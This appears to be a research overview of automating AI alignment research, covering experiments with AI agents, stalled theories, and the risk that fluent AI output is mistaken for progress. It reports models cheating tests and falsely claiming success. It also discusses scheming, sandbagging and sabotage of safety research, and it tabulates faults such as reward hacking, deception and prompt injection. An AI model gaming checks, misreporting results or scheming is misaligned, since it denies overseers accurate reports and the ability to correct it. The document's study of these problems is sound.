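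The author used this questioning to catch the gaps between Claude's claims and what Lean had verified, and expects that there are more. A gap can easily arise when the Lean theorem assumes something almost as strong as its conclusion. Asking the AI about this is much quicker than reading the formal statement, but the answers come from the system that made the mistake. A reader who knows Lean could do better by checking only the statements and definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proofs.

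The author doubts that this was faster than ordinary research, partly because the two are hard to compare, since working with AI shifts attention from the mathematics toward intuitions. The author had spent a couple of weeks working through the backlog of results, and compares this backlog to the technical debt that programmers build up by writing code in a hurry.

The model is also some way from real AI systems. Besides taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, it has these limitations:

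- It ignores updatelessness, the idea that an agent should sometimes keep to the plan it would have chosen before it learned certain facts.
- It ignores self-fulfilling prophecies, where a prediction helps to bring about what it predicts. An AI adviser that people trust could cause many of these.
- It deals only with outer alignment, which is the question of whether an AI system's training rewards the right thing. A system could have a perfect training signal and still learn to pursue something else.

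Nobody can use the results to build or test an AI system yet. The author has released a folder of conversations, AI-written summaries and recordings for others to build on, but warned that it probably contains some slop and expected a rough human-written draft to take at least two more weeks. The project does apply logical induction to an AI safety question that its inventors left open in 2016, and two people working part-time with an AI system got through a lot of work in about two months. The author has begun reading the material slowly to check whether the results are correct.

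### Automated researchers at Anthropic

AI has done the most measurable alignment work on problems that had not stalled. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues ran an experiment that mainly tested whether AI agents can repair ten known faults in language models. It also tested whether human ideas help the agents.

| Fault | What the model does wrong | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
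| Deception | Under pressure, states what it privately knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request that someone has disguised | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
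| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that a given source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives up the truth to agree with the user | 26% |

The last column shows how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the best method closed. For each fault, the agents had to improve the geometric mean of three to five benchmarks, so a method that did very well on two of them and nothing for a third scored zero. In each run, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked side by side on a small open model. An agent would propose a method and describe it in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitoring model then checked the code, and the agent trained the small model for about half an hour on one graphics processor.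 A separate program scored the results and kept one benchmark hidden.

The best methods also improved scores on the hidden benchmark for all ten faults and kept their benefit on models up to 4.7 times as large. But they made the models less capable, mostly by too little to fail the capability checks. Scores on a test of following instructions fell for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, and only a drop of more than about 11 to 13 points was sure to disqualify a method. The small models that improved most from the reward hacking fixes also lost ten points on school mathematics.

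The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea on each of the seven faults for which the 28 researchers had offered ideas. According to Anthropic's summary, the best human idea on deception closed 20% of the gap and the agents' best method closed 85%, though the paper gives 82% for the agents. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing the results, while the agents tried about 150 methods per fault and kept the best, which selects for lucky scores. The result is stronger evidence that agents can try many ideas quickly than that their ideas are better.

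The agents mostly used recent, popular ideas, so their work offers little evidence that automated research can revive neglected ones. For sycophancy, they relied on a 2023 method. For power seeking, 95% of their methods used preference optimization, a standard technique that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. For jailbreaks, they combined further safety training with a 2024 method that edits the direction inside a model associated with refusing requests.

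The literature survey at the start of each run encouraged this by prominently featuring the canonical papers on each fault. In the runs that accepted only novel methods, the winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 out of 100 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. The human ideas averaged 36 and 41. A follow-up could start runs with a survey of abandoned proposals and check whether any of those beat the popular methods. This would directly test whether automated research can rescue stalled ideas, and it would cost very little.

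The part of the study closest to practical use involved a much larger model. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some initial alignment training but not most of what Anthropic normally gives. It tried more than 50 sets of training data and raised the model's score to 65% on an audit of all ten faults together, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The best set had only about 2,400 examples. A slightly weaker model therefore did much of the work of aligning a stronger one, at least on faults people already knew how to measure. In this test, Sonnet could only create training data, not invent training methods.

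The earlier experiment by Wen and colleagues, on training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision, came closer to an open research question. The question matters because people may one day have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The top score of 1 means the strong model learned as much as it would have from correct answers. According to Anthropic, nine agents reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. This is striking progress, though on a question that already had a numerical measure of success.

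Chen and colleagues point out that agents have nothing to work towards when a fault has no benchmark. A fault may lack one because it is new, or because it was too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure, and it could still be dangerous in a stronger model. ARC's estimators are meant to catch failures too rare to show up in testing, so a working estimator could supply the missing score. It would have to handle trained models of realistic size, and ARC is a long way from that. Hilton (2026) reports in *AlgZoo* that, in ARC's collection of tiny test cases, the largest trained model its researchers more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 parameters and failed. The small models that Chen and colleagues' agents repaired have at least two billion parameters.

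## Could fast AI output be mistaken for a payoff?

ARC's researchers kept studying the disproof of their conjecture after Lean had accepted it, but they had only one result to examine, on a question they knew well. A team that receives a hundred results a week about a theory it half understands can't study each one as closely, and some will look like payoffs when they aren't. A developer might then adopt a safety method that doesn't work, or researchers might drop a question that is still open.

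### Errors that reviewers are likely to miss

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, make the most detailed case for this worry in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They examine a plan in which each generation of AI agents does the research needed to make the next generation safe. At every step, people and agents together produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is not *scheming*, meaning pursuing a hidden goal. If the estimate is high enough, the developer deploys the model, which then helps to assess its successor.

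Bowkis and colleagues focus on research by well-meaning agents that is persuasive but wrong. They set aside sabotage by the agents and cases where the research fails and everyone knows it.

They distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise, such as judging whether a photograph shows a bus, because anyone can do them. Others are hard to supervise because human judgement about them is systematically flawed, so adding more reviewers doesn't remove the error. These include deciding how much an experiment on a small, harmless model reveals about a powerful one, and choosing which research directions deserve more resources, as a funder of stalled ideas has to do.

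AI agents learn partly from human approval, so the mistakes that remain tend to be ones people miss. Suppose that 20 of 100 AI-written papers contain a serious error, 16 of them obvious and four subtle, and that reviewers catch 90% of obvious errors and 10% of subtle ones. The reviewers reject about 15 papers, and about 6% of the papers they pass are wrong. Suppose the developer then trains the agent on the reviewers' verdicts, and this turns half the obvious errors into correct work and the other half into subtle errors. The reviewers now reject only about one paper, but about 11% of the papers they pass are wrong. Judged by the rejection rate alone, the agent would seem to have improved greatly, even though the share of published papers that are wrong has nearly doubled.

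These numbers are invented, and the outcome depends on them. If training had corrected all the obvious errors, fewer than 4% of the published papers would be wrong. In this example, the published work gets worse once training hides more than about one in six of the obvious errors. Nobody has measured that fraction for real alignment research.

Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to make other mistakes that reviewers aren't used to looking for. For example, an agent might reveal to a model that it is being tested by naming a file "scheming_test.py". The volume of AI output also pressures reviewers to hurry, and some arguments may eventually be too alien for people to follow.

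Their evidence from current models includes impossible coding tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. The unsolved problem behind a stalled idea may also be impossible as stated, and the person who poses it doesn't know whether it is. An agent that tends to deliver something instead of reporting failure is a poor tool for finding out.

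### Ten papers with one shared assumption

Sound results can also add up to a bad conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new model is not scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave.

Some made-up figures show how much this matters. Suppose that a safe model always produces a reassuring result, and that a scheming model does so in one experiment out of three. Someone who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the model is scheming, and who treats ten reassuring papers as independent experiments, will conclude that the chance has fallen to about 1 in 59,000. But suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that if it is wrong, every experiment will look reassuring whether or not the model is scheming. The chance of scheming is then about 1 in 11, and another thousand papers of the same kind would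 barely change that.

Shared assumptions are easy to spot when two papers use the same technique, but hard to spot when they come from the agents' common training or their human reviewers' biases. Rival human teams share assumptions too, but copies of one model probably share more.

Sciences usually recover from such mistakes by trying again. Physicists long believed that a substance called the luminiferous aether carried light, and gave up the idea after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905. But in alignment, an over-optimistic assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

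This part of the argument applies mainly late in an idea's development, when a developer relies on the theory to decide whether a model is safe. If an AI system persuades infra-Bayesian theorists to adopt a bad definition before then, they may lose a year, but later work can expose the mistake and nobody gets hurt. Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect more undetected errors from AI than from people, but they don't measure the difference.

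### Why Carlsmith is more hopeful

Carlsmith thinks people have "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely, but he lists many ways to fail. People might be unable to tell good research from bad. The AI systems might scheme by sabotaging their research or by *sandbagging*, deliberately withholding good work. Alignment is also a young field, with few examples of excellent work to train on and few experts to give feedback. Even if the AI researchers are capable and trustworthy, developers might not give them enough time, computing power or staff.

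His optimism depends on the kind of research people have to evaluate. Research is easiest to evaluate when the goal is to raise a number. Next comes what he calls normal science, where researchers test hypotheses by experiment or check mathematics by established methods. The hardest is conceptual research, such as philosophy or futurism, where people can do little but think about whether an argument is right. He thinks humanity has a much weaker record of reaching agreement in such fields.

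A stalled theory usually mixes normal science with conceptual claims. The theorems of logical induction are normal science, but the claim that a logical inductor is a good model of an AI system is conceptual. Readers may trust that claim more than they should because the theorems are proven, particularly if an AI system has written up both in the same confident style.

Carlsmith's main reason for hope is still that AI experiments can improve evaluation. AI systems could test ways of helping people judge research, or study how models behave when they move from tasks people can check to tasks people can't. He thinks the second kind of experiment could be extremely powerful if the models aren't scheming. Every industry that wants to automate difficult work also needs better evaluation, so he expects plenty of money to go into it. But he warns that these industries may solve the problem too late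 for alignment, and that some alignment research may be harder to evaluate than anything they do.

Bowkis and colleagues are less confident about the experimental work. Even an experiment that seems clear-cut involves judgements about what to test and what the result implies. They also doubt that existing methods of AI-assisted oversight will be enough. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue over a claim, and a person only has to judge one disputed step. That works for a chain of deductions, but a safety assessment combines many uncertain and related pieces of evidence, and no existing method combines such evidence satisfactorily. The disagreement is partly about whether people will get the chance to correct a bad assessment, since Carlsmith's plan relies on improving evaluation as the work proceeds.

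### A theorem that passes Lean and proves nothing useful

Mathematical results can also be mistaken for a payoff, even though Lean rejects invalid proofs. The following short theorem, about ARC's original problem of training a reporter to answer questions honestly, shows what Lean leaves unchecked.

```
theorem reporter_is_honest {Question Answer : Type}
    (truth report : Question → Answer)
    (checked : Question → Prop)
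    (passed : ∀ q, checked q → report q = truth q)
    (generalizes :
      (∀ q, checked q → report q = truth q) →
        ∀ q, report q = truth q) :
    ∀ q, report q = truth q :=
  generalizes passed
```

For each question q, "truth q" is the correct answer and "report q" is the reporter's answer. The label "checked" marks the questions that people can verify. The assumption "passed" is that the reporter answered all of those correctly, and the assumption "generalizes" is that if it did, it answers every other question correctly too. The last line applies "generalizes" to "passed" to prove that the reporter is honest about everything.

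The proof is valid, but its assumption "generalizes" is the entire unsolved problem. The reporter that works out what a person watching the video would believe also passes every checked question, but the assumption is false for that reporter. Lean's command for listing the axioms behind a proof wouldn't flag this assumption, because the assumption is part of the theorem's statement.

The assumption is easy to spot in a theorem this short. In a development with hundreds of definitions, it could sit in a separate file as one condition in the definition of a "well-trained" reporter, and the final theorem would mention only that term. The gaps found in the project on trust between logical inductors suggest that AI systems produce such theorems without intending to mislead.

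A loose definition can also mislead, even without a suspicious assumption. If an honest reporter is defined as one that answers every checked question correctly, a perfect test record proves honesty, even though the dangerous questions are the ones people can't check.

A theorem can also be true only because nothing satisfies its assumptions. If ARC's six desired properties conflict, no estimator can have them all. Lean would then accept a proof that every estimator with all six properties is perfectly accurate, and also a proof that every such estimator is always wrong. An AI system that worked from the six properties could produce a large and impressive theory of estimators that can't exist.

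Formal mathematics can make almost any claim look respectable. According to the LessWrong post *Admissibility of Mathematical Evidence*, an AI system produced valid formal mathematics in support of Time Cube, a crank theory that each day is four days. The 42% of OpenAI's October results that came with complete Lean proofs mostly avoided this difficulty, because mathematicians already agreed on what the problems meant and why they mattered.

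Some theorists would reply that they never meant their theorems to describe real AI systems. *Scrying, Modeling, and Nerdsnipe*, an essay by a researcher in the field, distinguishes mathematical modelling, which makes predictions about real systems, from "scrying", which means studying one thing closely in the hope of getting ideas about another. The essay classes MIRI's work on logical induction as scrying. That work aimed to reduce confusion about how an agent can reason about a world it is part of.

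On this view, the value of a theorem lies in the ideas people get from working on it, so a correct theorem is not a payoff even when its assumptions hold. The essay's author expects that learning whether each of their existing conjectures is true would not speed up their agenda much, because the next conjectures come from the proofs. The author also warns that researchers can become so interested in the mathematics that they forget its purpose. AI systems that supply endless new theorems would make this easier. A model has an advantage here, because people can see when its predictions are wrong.

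### Strong results on the wrong measure

Experimental research can go wrong in a similar way. The interpretability researchers who could explain 40–60% of some behaviour had true results, and a search for sabotage would have found nothing. But their measure, typically how well their explanation reconstructed the behaviour, gave little idea of how far they still had to go.

The field did change course, at least partly because other researchers read the work and objected to it. If AI systems had produced fifty times as many interpretability papers while the critics worked at their old speed, the weak measure would probably have lasted longer, and more research would have relied on it.

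This kind of mistake may be harder to find than the one in the toy theorem, because a careful reader can find the assumption in the theorem's statement, while an experimental paper rarely states the assumption that its measure tracks what the researchers care about. ARC's estimation contest had the same problem on a small scale, when ARC learned less than it had hoped from methods that did well on the leaderboard.

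The work of Anthropic's automated researchers on ten faults also relies on automated audits, which the company describes as only proxies for real-world misalignment. Anthropic did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, the kind of trial-and-error training that developers use to make models more capable. Without such a test, it is hard to know how much of the 65% audit score would remain in a finished product.

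### Can AI systems judge research?

If AI systems could tell important results from unimportant ones, they could filter their own output. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher, after discussion, was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points above the other. A model has to pick the proposal that the researcher preferred.

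The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, picked correctly 60% of the time, and the rest did no better than chance. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would pick correctly 77% of the time. The models date from about October 2025 to the summer of 2026, a period when AI made large gains in mathematics but little visible progress on this benchmark.

With only 92 pairs, a model with arbitrary preferences will score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of cases. Fable 5's 60% is at the edge of that range, and it is about what we would expect from the best of 19 models if they all had arbitrary, unrelated preferences. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on each answer, and from 46% to 58% in a harder version of the test. This is some evidence that its score wasn't just luck, but both results come from the same few pairs.

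The gap between 60% and 77% is probably real, though its size could plausibly be anywhere between about 4 and 30 points. Even that range is too narrow, because the 92 pairs come from only 50 proposals and some proposals appear in ten pairs. The benchmark can't show whether a new model is five points better than an old one. Reducing the margin of error to three points would take about 1,000 independent pairs.

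The 77% is also a measure of agreement, and nobody knows which proposals would have produced good research. Researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussion and without any filter for confidence, which is barely above chance. Discussion and a filter for strong confidence together raised agreement to 68%, and the larger score gap raised it further. So the researchers share a sense of quality only in the clearer cases. About a fifth of their disagreements came from weighing importance, feasibility and novelty differently, and slightly more came from different expectations about how experiments would turn out.

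A commenter on the LessWrong announcement of *TASTE* thought that neither side had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and an hour to discuss them, or about ten minutes each. That may be enough time to spot a muddled experiment, but it is hardly enough to judge an unfamiliar theory. All the proposals were for experimental work, so the benchmark gives no direct evidence of how well models or people judge stalled theoretical ideas.

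The researchers and the models were both instructed to ignore how closely a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. The models still favoured proposals that answered the question well, and when Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs it affected. That is a gain of only about three pairs, but a preference for work that fits the request is a bad trait in a reviewer who has to decide whether the request made sense.

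Experts reviewed proposals for *IdeaTaste* without knowing which came from AI systems and which from human papers published in 2026. The AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success, as one would expect if AI output could be mistaken for a payoff. Proposals with ideas that no human paper shared did worst, which weakens the hope that they were good ideas people had overlooked. This is also discouraging for stalled ideas, because reviving one means backing an approach that most of a field has left.

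Epoch AI, a research group, tested models on its own staff's everyday tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects. In October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a November repeat of the exercise with six models. Fable 5.2 reached 82%, but no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task.

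In Epoch's research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, had trouble picking out the key findings and preferred their own output to better work by people. The tasks come from one organisation, whose staff graded them by hand, so the exact scores matter less than the kinds of mistake. If a model favours its own work, it is a weak check on the many results its copies produce.

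The best evidence that AI has good research judgement comes from tasks with clear scores. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had models design experiments on eight problems from AI development while a separate AI system wrote all the code. For each problem, they compared how much computing each model and the best of at least two human experts needed to reach the same result. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The uncertainty range is 1.15 to 4.37, so the model was probably better than the experts, though perhaps only slightly.

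Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems for the models, picking ones with quick feedback and easily verified results. A model that designs excellent experiments for a given goal may still be unable to tell whether the goal is worth reaching, so their findings are compatible with the poor results on *TASTE*. The findings suggest that an AI researcher could do a lot for infra-Bayesianism once someone specifies a test that matters, but could help much less in deciding which test that should be.

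### How researchers could catch a false payoff

Some of these dangers take fairly little effort to fix. Mistakes in definitions are often easier to expose than to prevent. A person may be unable to say whether a definition of honesty is right, but can easily recognise a reporter that satisfies it and still lies. Researchers could ask AI systems to search for such examples before anyone builds on a definition, much as the breaker did in ARC's game. For the loose definition above, an AI system would immediately find a reporter that answers every checked question correctly and every other question falsely.

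Lean can help here too, because a team can require a concrete object that satisfies all of a theorem's assumptions. This rules out theorems that are true only because nothing satisfies their assumptions. The team can also ask an AI system to remove the assumptions one at a time and report which ones the proof needs. In the toy theorem, this would quickly show that everything depends on "generalizes". An AI system found a counterexample to ARC's conjecture that people had missed, which is evidence that the approach can work on a current research problem. But a definition may still be bad when a search finds nothing wrong with it, particularly if the AI system that searched has the same blind spots as the one that proposed the definition.

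A check needs to be independent of the theory behind the results it is checking. In the example of ten papers with a shared theory, the chance of scheming stayed at 1 in 11 however many similar papers were added. One more reassuring experiment of the same strength that didn't rely on that theory would lower the chance to about 1 in 31. A team would therefore learn more from one check by people or models with a different approach than from hundreds of further results from the same agents. Using a model from another company helps somewhat, though companies train their models on much of the same text.

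Theories that make predictions about real models are easier to check. If ARC claims that an estimator can calculate how often a network misbehaves, anyone can run the network a million times and compare. That test can't measure failures that happen once in 10¹⁸ runs, but researchers could see whether the estimator stays accurate as failures go from one in a hundred to one in a million. If it became less accurate over that range, they would have good reason not to trust it for rarer failures. Logical induction has no comparable prediction to test yet, so many new theorems about it would be much easier to mistake for progress.

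Researchers could also measure AI judgement on theory directly. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing agents on research that people completed after the agents' training data ended, so that only the testers know the right answer. ARC's recent work would suit this test. Testers could give a model the conjecture about cumulative squared error as it stood before the disproof, and ask whether a finite total was a good substitute for "mechanistic". A model with good judgement might notice the problem that people found with quasi-Monte Carlo methods. A few dozen such cases would show more about whether AI systems can steer a stalled theory than a large number of proofs would. Collecting them would take time from the few people who know the theories well enough.

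## Would anyone set AI to work on stalled ideas, and would the results come in time?

A stalled theory with good definitions and careful checkers could still get no AI labour, because AI companies own the strongest models and most of the computing power that runs them, and may use them for other work. Even with plenty of AI labour, its results could come too late to affect the systems it was meant to make safe.

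### Who decides what AI researchers work on

In a comment on Nesov's post about leaving unfinished theory for AI to complete, Nikola Jurkovic said he thought AI agents would pursue an agenda only if company leaders chose it or deferred to agents that chose it. He therefore thought theorists' work would probably come to nothing unless they built up their credibility and a widely accepted account of how their research would help. He also expected a period when agents could carry out research but not manage it. Companies would then want human experts to supervise the agents, and would be less likely to hire a theorist without recognisable credentials.

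Jurkovic saw some hope that agents would notice a neglected idea themselves and persuade their leaders to pursue it. Chen and colleagues' agents could choose their own methods and mostly chose recent, popular ones, so this seems unlikely for now.

Another commenter, johnswentworth, thought Jurkovic had the wrong decision-makers in mind. He argued that no company has a lasting lead and that companies don't keep their best models private for long. As long as one company keeps selling models close to its best, outside researchers can use them on any agenda they like. On this view, theorists should spend time learning to use AI researchers well and don't need to win over executives.

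Lucas Teixeira replied that the companies' advantage is computing power. He expected that once AI can do research, they would use more of that power on their own projects than on serving customers, so outsiders with the same model would still fall behind. johnswentworth doubted that every company would do this, since building models and using them are different skills, and he doubted that alignment research needs much computing power.

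Thane Ruthenis thought companies might stop selling their best models for ordinary business reasons. A model very useful for cyberattacks could bring lawsuits and political pressure, and a company may earn more by keeping a model that can run a business than by selling access to it. Companies might also sell only to large customers whose identity they have checked. Ruthenis added that a short delay matters more when progress is fast. If AI improves at twice the old pace, a model that is 90 days behind is missing 180 days of progress at the old pace. At ten times the old pace, it is missing about two and a half years.

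### What outside theorists could use in 2026

On theorems, events in 2026 mostly support johnswentworth. The project on trust between logical inductors ran on Claude Opus 4.8, with no company directing it. Competition also kept several strong models on the market. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind. On cybersecurity tests, the best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. If the gap in mathematics is similar and every company stopped selling its models, theorists would fall only about half a year behind, at least while somebody kept publishing open models.

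Computing power isn't much of an obstacle to theory either. A small non-profit could afford to spend $100,000, which would buy between 9 and 90 results on open problems at the rough prices and success rate of OpenAI's October release.

Companies have held back their strongest models. Google first gave Gemini 4 Argon only to selected cyber defenders and partners, according to IBTimes UK's *Gemini 4 Argon Matches GPT-6 Astra on Key Benchmarks* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), dated 30 September, rated it level with GPT-6 Astra while the public still couldn't use it. That delay was short, as Google released the model about two weeks later, but other models stay inside the companies for longer. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford as saying that companies have unreleased models stronger than the public ones and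 run their AI with something like 10,000 times more computing power than outsiders.

One of these internal models disproved ARC's conjecture, and ARC benefited from it through a collaboration with OpenAI. Ruthenis had hoped for this kind of arrangement, in which trusted alignment researchers get early access. The case also partly supports Jurkovic, because ARC is well known and had a precise conjecture to offer. Newcomers with an unfamiliar theory might have found it harder to interest OpenAI.

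Some public models also come with limits on AI development, such as the one Anthropic placed on Claude Fable 5. Proving a theorem about logical inductors is far from building a frontier language model, but someone training a large language model with an infra-Bayesian method might well run into the limit. These restrictions would therefore matter most when a theory is ready to test on a real model.

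Company leaders' decisions would also matter for infra-Bayesianism. Suppose it were the best route to alignment, and the evidence convinced AI safety researchers but did little to persuade executives or other machine learning researchers. A company would be very unlikely to devote all its automated alignment researchers to it. Supporters of infra-Bayesianism might then look for a related agenda that companies find easier to understand, and companies would probably be easier to persuade to pursue ARC's work.

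The example sets a high bar, since a theory can make progress on far less than a company's whole supply. Outsiders could use public models to prove the theorems and build toy agents, but they couldn't make a developer train its next model differently. A company that doesn't respect an agenda can therefore prevent most kinds of payoff, even though it can't do much to stop the proofs.

### Which research speeds up first

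Even if theorists get all the AI labour they can use, other people will be using AI for capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* examines which kind of research will speed up first. A takeoff is a period in which AI improves very rapidly, largely through its own contributions. The post describes two possible worlds. In one, AI makes capabilities research ten times faster in 2030, but safety research doesn't get a large speed-up until 2032. In the other, safety research speeds up in 2030 and solves its main problems before capabilities research accelerates.

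To judge which is more likely, the author scored ten research areas from 1 to 10 on seven factors, where a high score means AI should speed the area up sooner. The five safety areas are interpretability, alignment theory, scalable oversight, AI control and tests for dangerous capabilities. The other five cover ways to make models more capable or cheaper. The table shows the weights, the scores for alignment theory, and averages calculated from the author's scores.

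| Factor | Weight | Alignment theory | Average of the five safety areas | Average of the five capabilities areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 2.1 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Engineering more than insight | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Plenty of data to train on | 0.2 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| Clear feedback | 2.5 | 1.4 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Limited by labour, not computing power | 2.5 | 10.0 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
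| Low risk from scheming AI | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Incentive for companies to automate it | 0.5 | 1.9 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Weighted average | | 4.04 | 5.21 | 6.45 |

The author concluded that most capabilities areas would become ten times faster before safety research did. Alignment theory ranked last of the ten areas. Its only high score was for needing almost no computing power, and without that factor its average would be 1.6.

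The numbers are rough. The author spent about a week on the forecast, combined their own ratings with those from three AI systems, and warned that the result is sensitive to the weights. The model also leaves out how well people can divide the work and where they delay it, both of which matter a lot for a stalled theory.

The feedback score of 1.4 looks too low for proving alignment theorems already stated in Lean, where feedback is about as clear as it gets. If theory scored 9.1 on this factor, as research on training efficiency does, its average would rise from 4.04 to 6.29, nearly level with capabilities research. The low score still seems right for formalization, so a single score for alignment theory averages a very fast activity with a very slow one.

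The task-length scores may also be too high for capabilities research. Once AI systems can do week-long tasks, testing whether a new version is better may take weeks, unless researchers find a quicker substitute. Many alignment experiments would still take minutes or hours. But the author may have overestimated how much a shortage of computing power will slow capabilities research. Without that factor, the gap between the two averages grows from 1.2 points to 3.2.

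One reader objected that the model assumes capabilities research needs little creativity, even though new ideas such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, have opened new lines of progress. The author agreed that the forecast would be much less relevant if progress came to depend on a different kind of AI.

### How fast capabilities research was moving in late 2026

The post also quotes an earlier forecast in which experts gave a 20% chance that AI research and development would become three times faster by 2029, while forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. By late 2026, the evidence on the actual pace was mixed.

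Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. AI was automating some parts of the work, and people remained involved. On 29 November, however, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs by itself and said people would keep overseeing it.

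The two statements may be compatible. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but a company can release versions of one generation faster without the next generation arriving any sooner. There were also three releases between the report and Kavukcuoglu's interview. Still, a company's formal assessment of its own risks probably deserves more weight than an interview about its products.

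The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks there and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

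The cause of the speed-up is also in dispute. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. nostalgebraist, a LessWrong writer, suggests that Anthropic got the same one-off gain in late 2025. If so, AI assistance contributed less to the speed-up, and there is less reason to expect another doubling. Epoch AI's finding that reasoning models improve two to three times as fast as other models gives this explanation some support. METR itself thought that other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025 than later.

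OpenAI's data show a sharper change. In November it published the *pretraining loss* of 13 models, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. METR's analysis of the figures, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) objects that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that it could have produced the same curve with little help from AI by fixing that problem, applying two years of ordinary human research at once and using computing power it already had.

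A sevenfold speed-up is therefore a poor estimate of how much AI accelerates capabilities research, and twofold is a better guess for the company METR studied. But even a good measurement is out of date when it appears, because acceleration in capabilities shows up only once somebody has built the improved model, as METR (2026) noted in July. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) still finds it plausible that a shortage of computing power will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. Nobody seems to have made a comparable measurement for alignment theory.

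### Whether a theory would arrive in time

A theory that gets faster can still lose ground. Suppose it needs T more years at the old pace, without AI, and AI makes it *a* times faster. Suppose also that AI systems would have become dangerous enough to need the theory in D years at the old pace, and AI makes capabilities research *c* times faster. The theory arrives in time if

T / a < D / c, or equivalently a / c > T / D.

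If a theory needs 20 years and the deadline is 10 years away, AI has to speed up the theory more than twice as much as it speeds up capabilities for the theory to arrive in time. The table shows how early or late a 20-year theory would arrive with each of the three speed-ups calculated earlier.

| Speed-up of the theory | Theory finished in | Capabilities at the old pace (deadline in 10 years) | Capabilities twice as fast (5 years) | Capabilities ten times as fast (1 year) |
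|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 12 years | 2 years late | 7 years late | 11 years late |
| 3.3 | 6.1 years | 3.9 years early | 1.1 years late | 5.1 years late |
| 29 | 8 months | 9.3 years early | 4.3 years early | 4 months early |

The deadline is invented, and real speeds would change over time. But the middle row shows how a modest acceleration in capabilities, about the size METR estimated at Anthropic, can make an otherwise useful result arrive too late. The theory in the last row arrives in time in every column.

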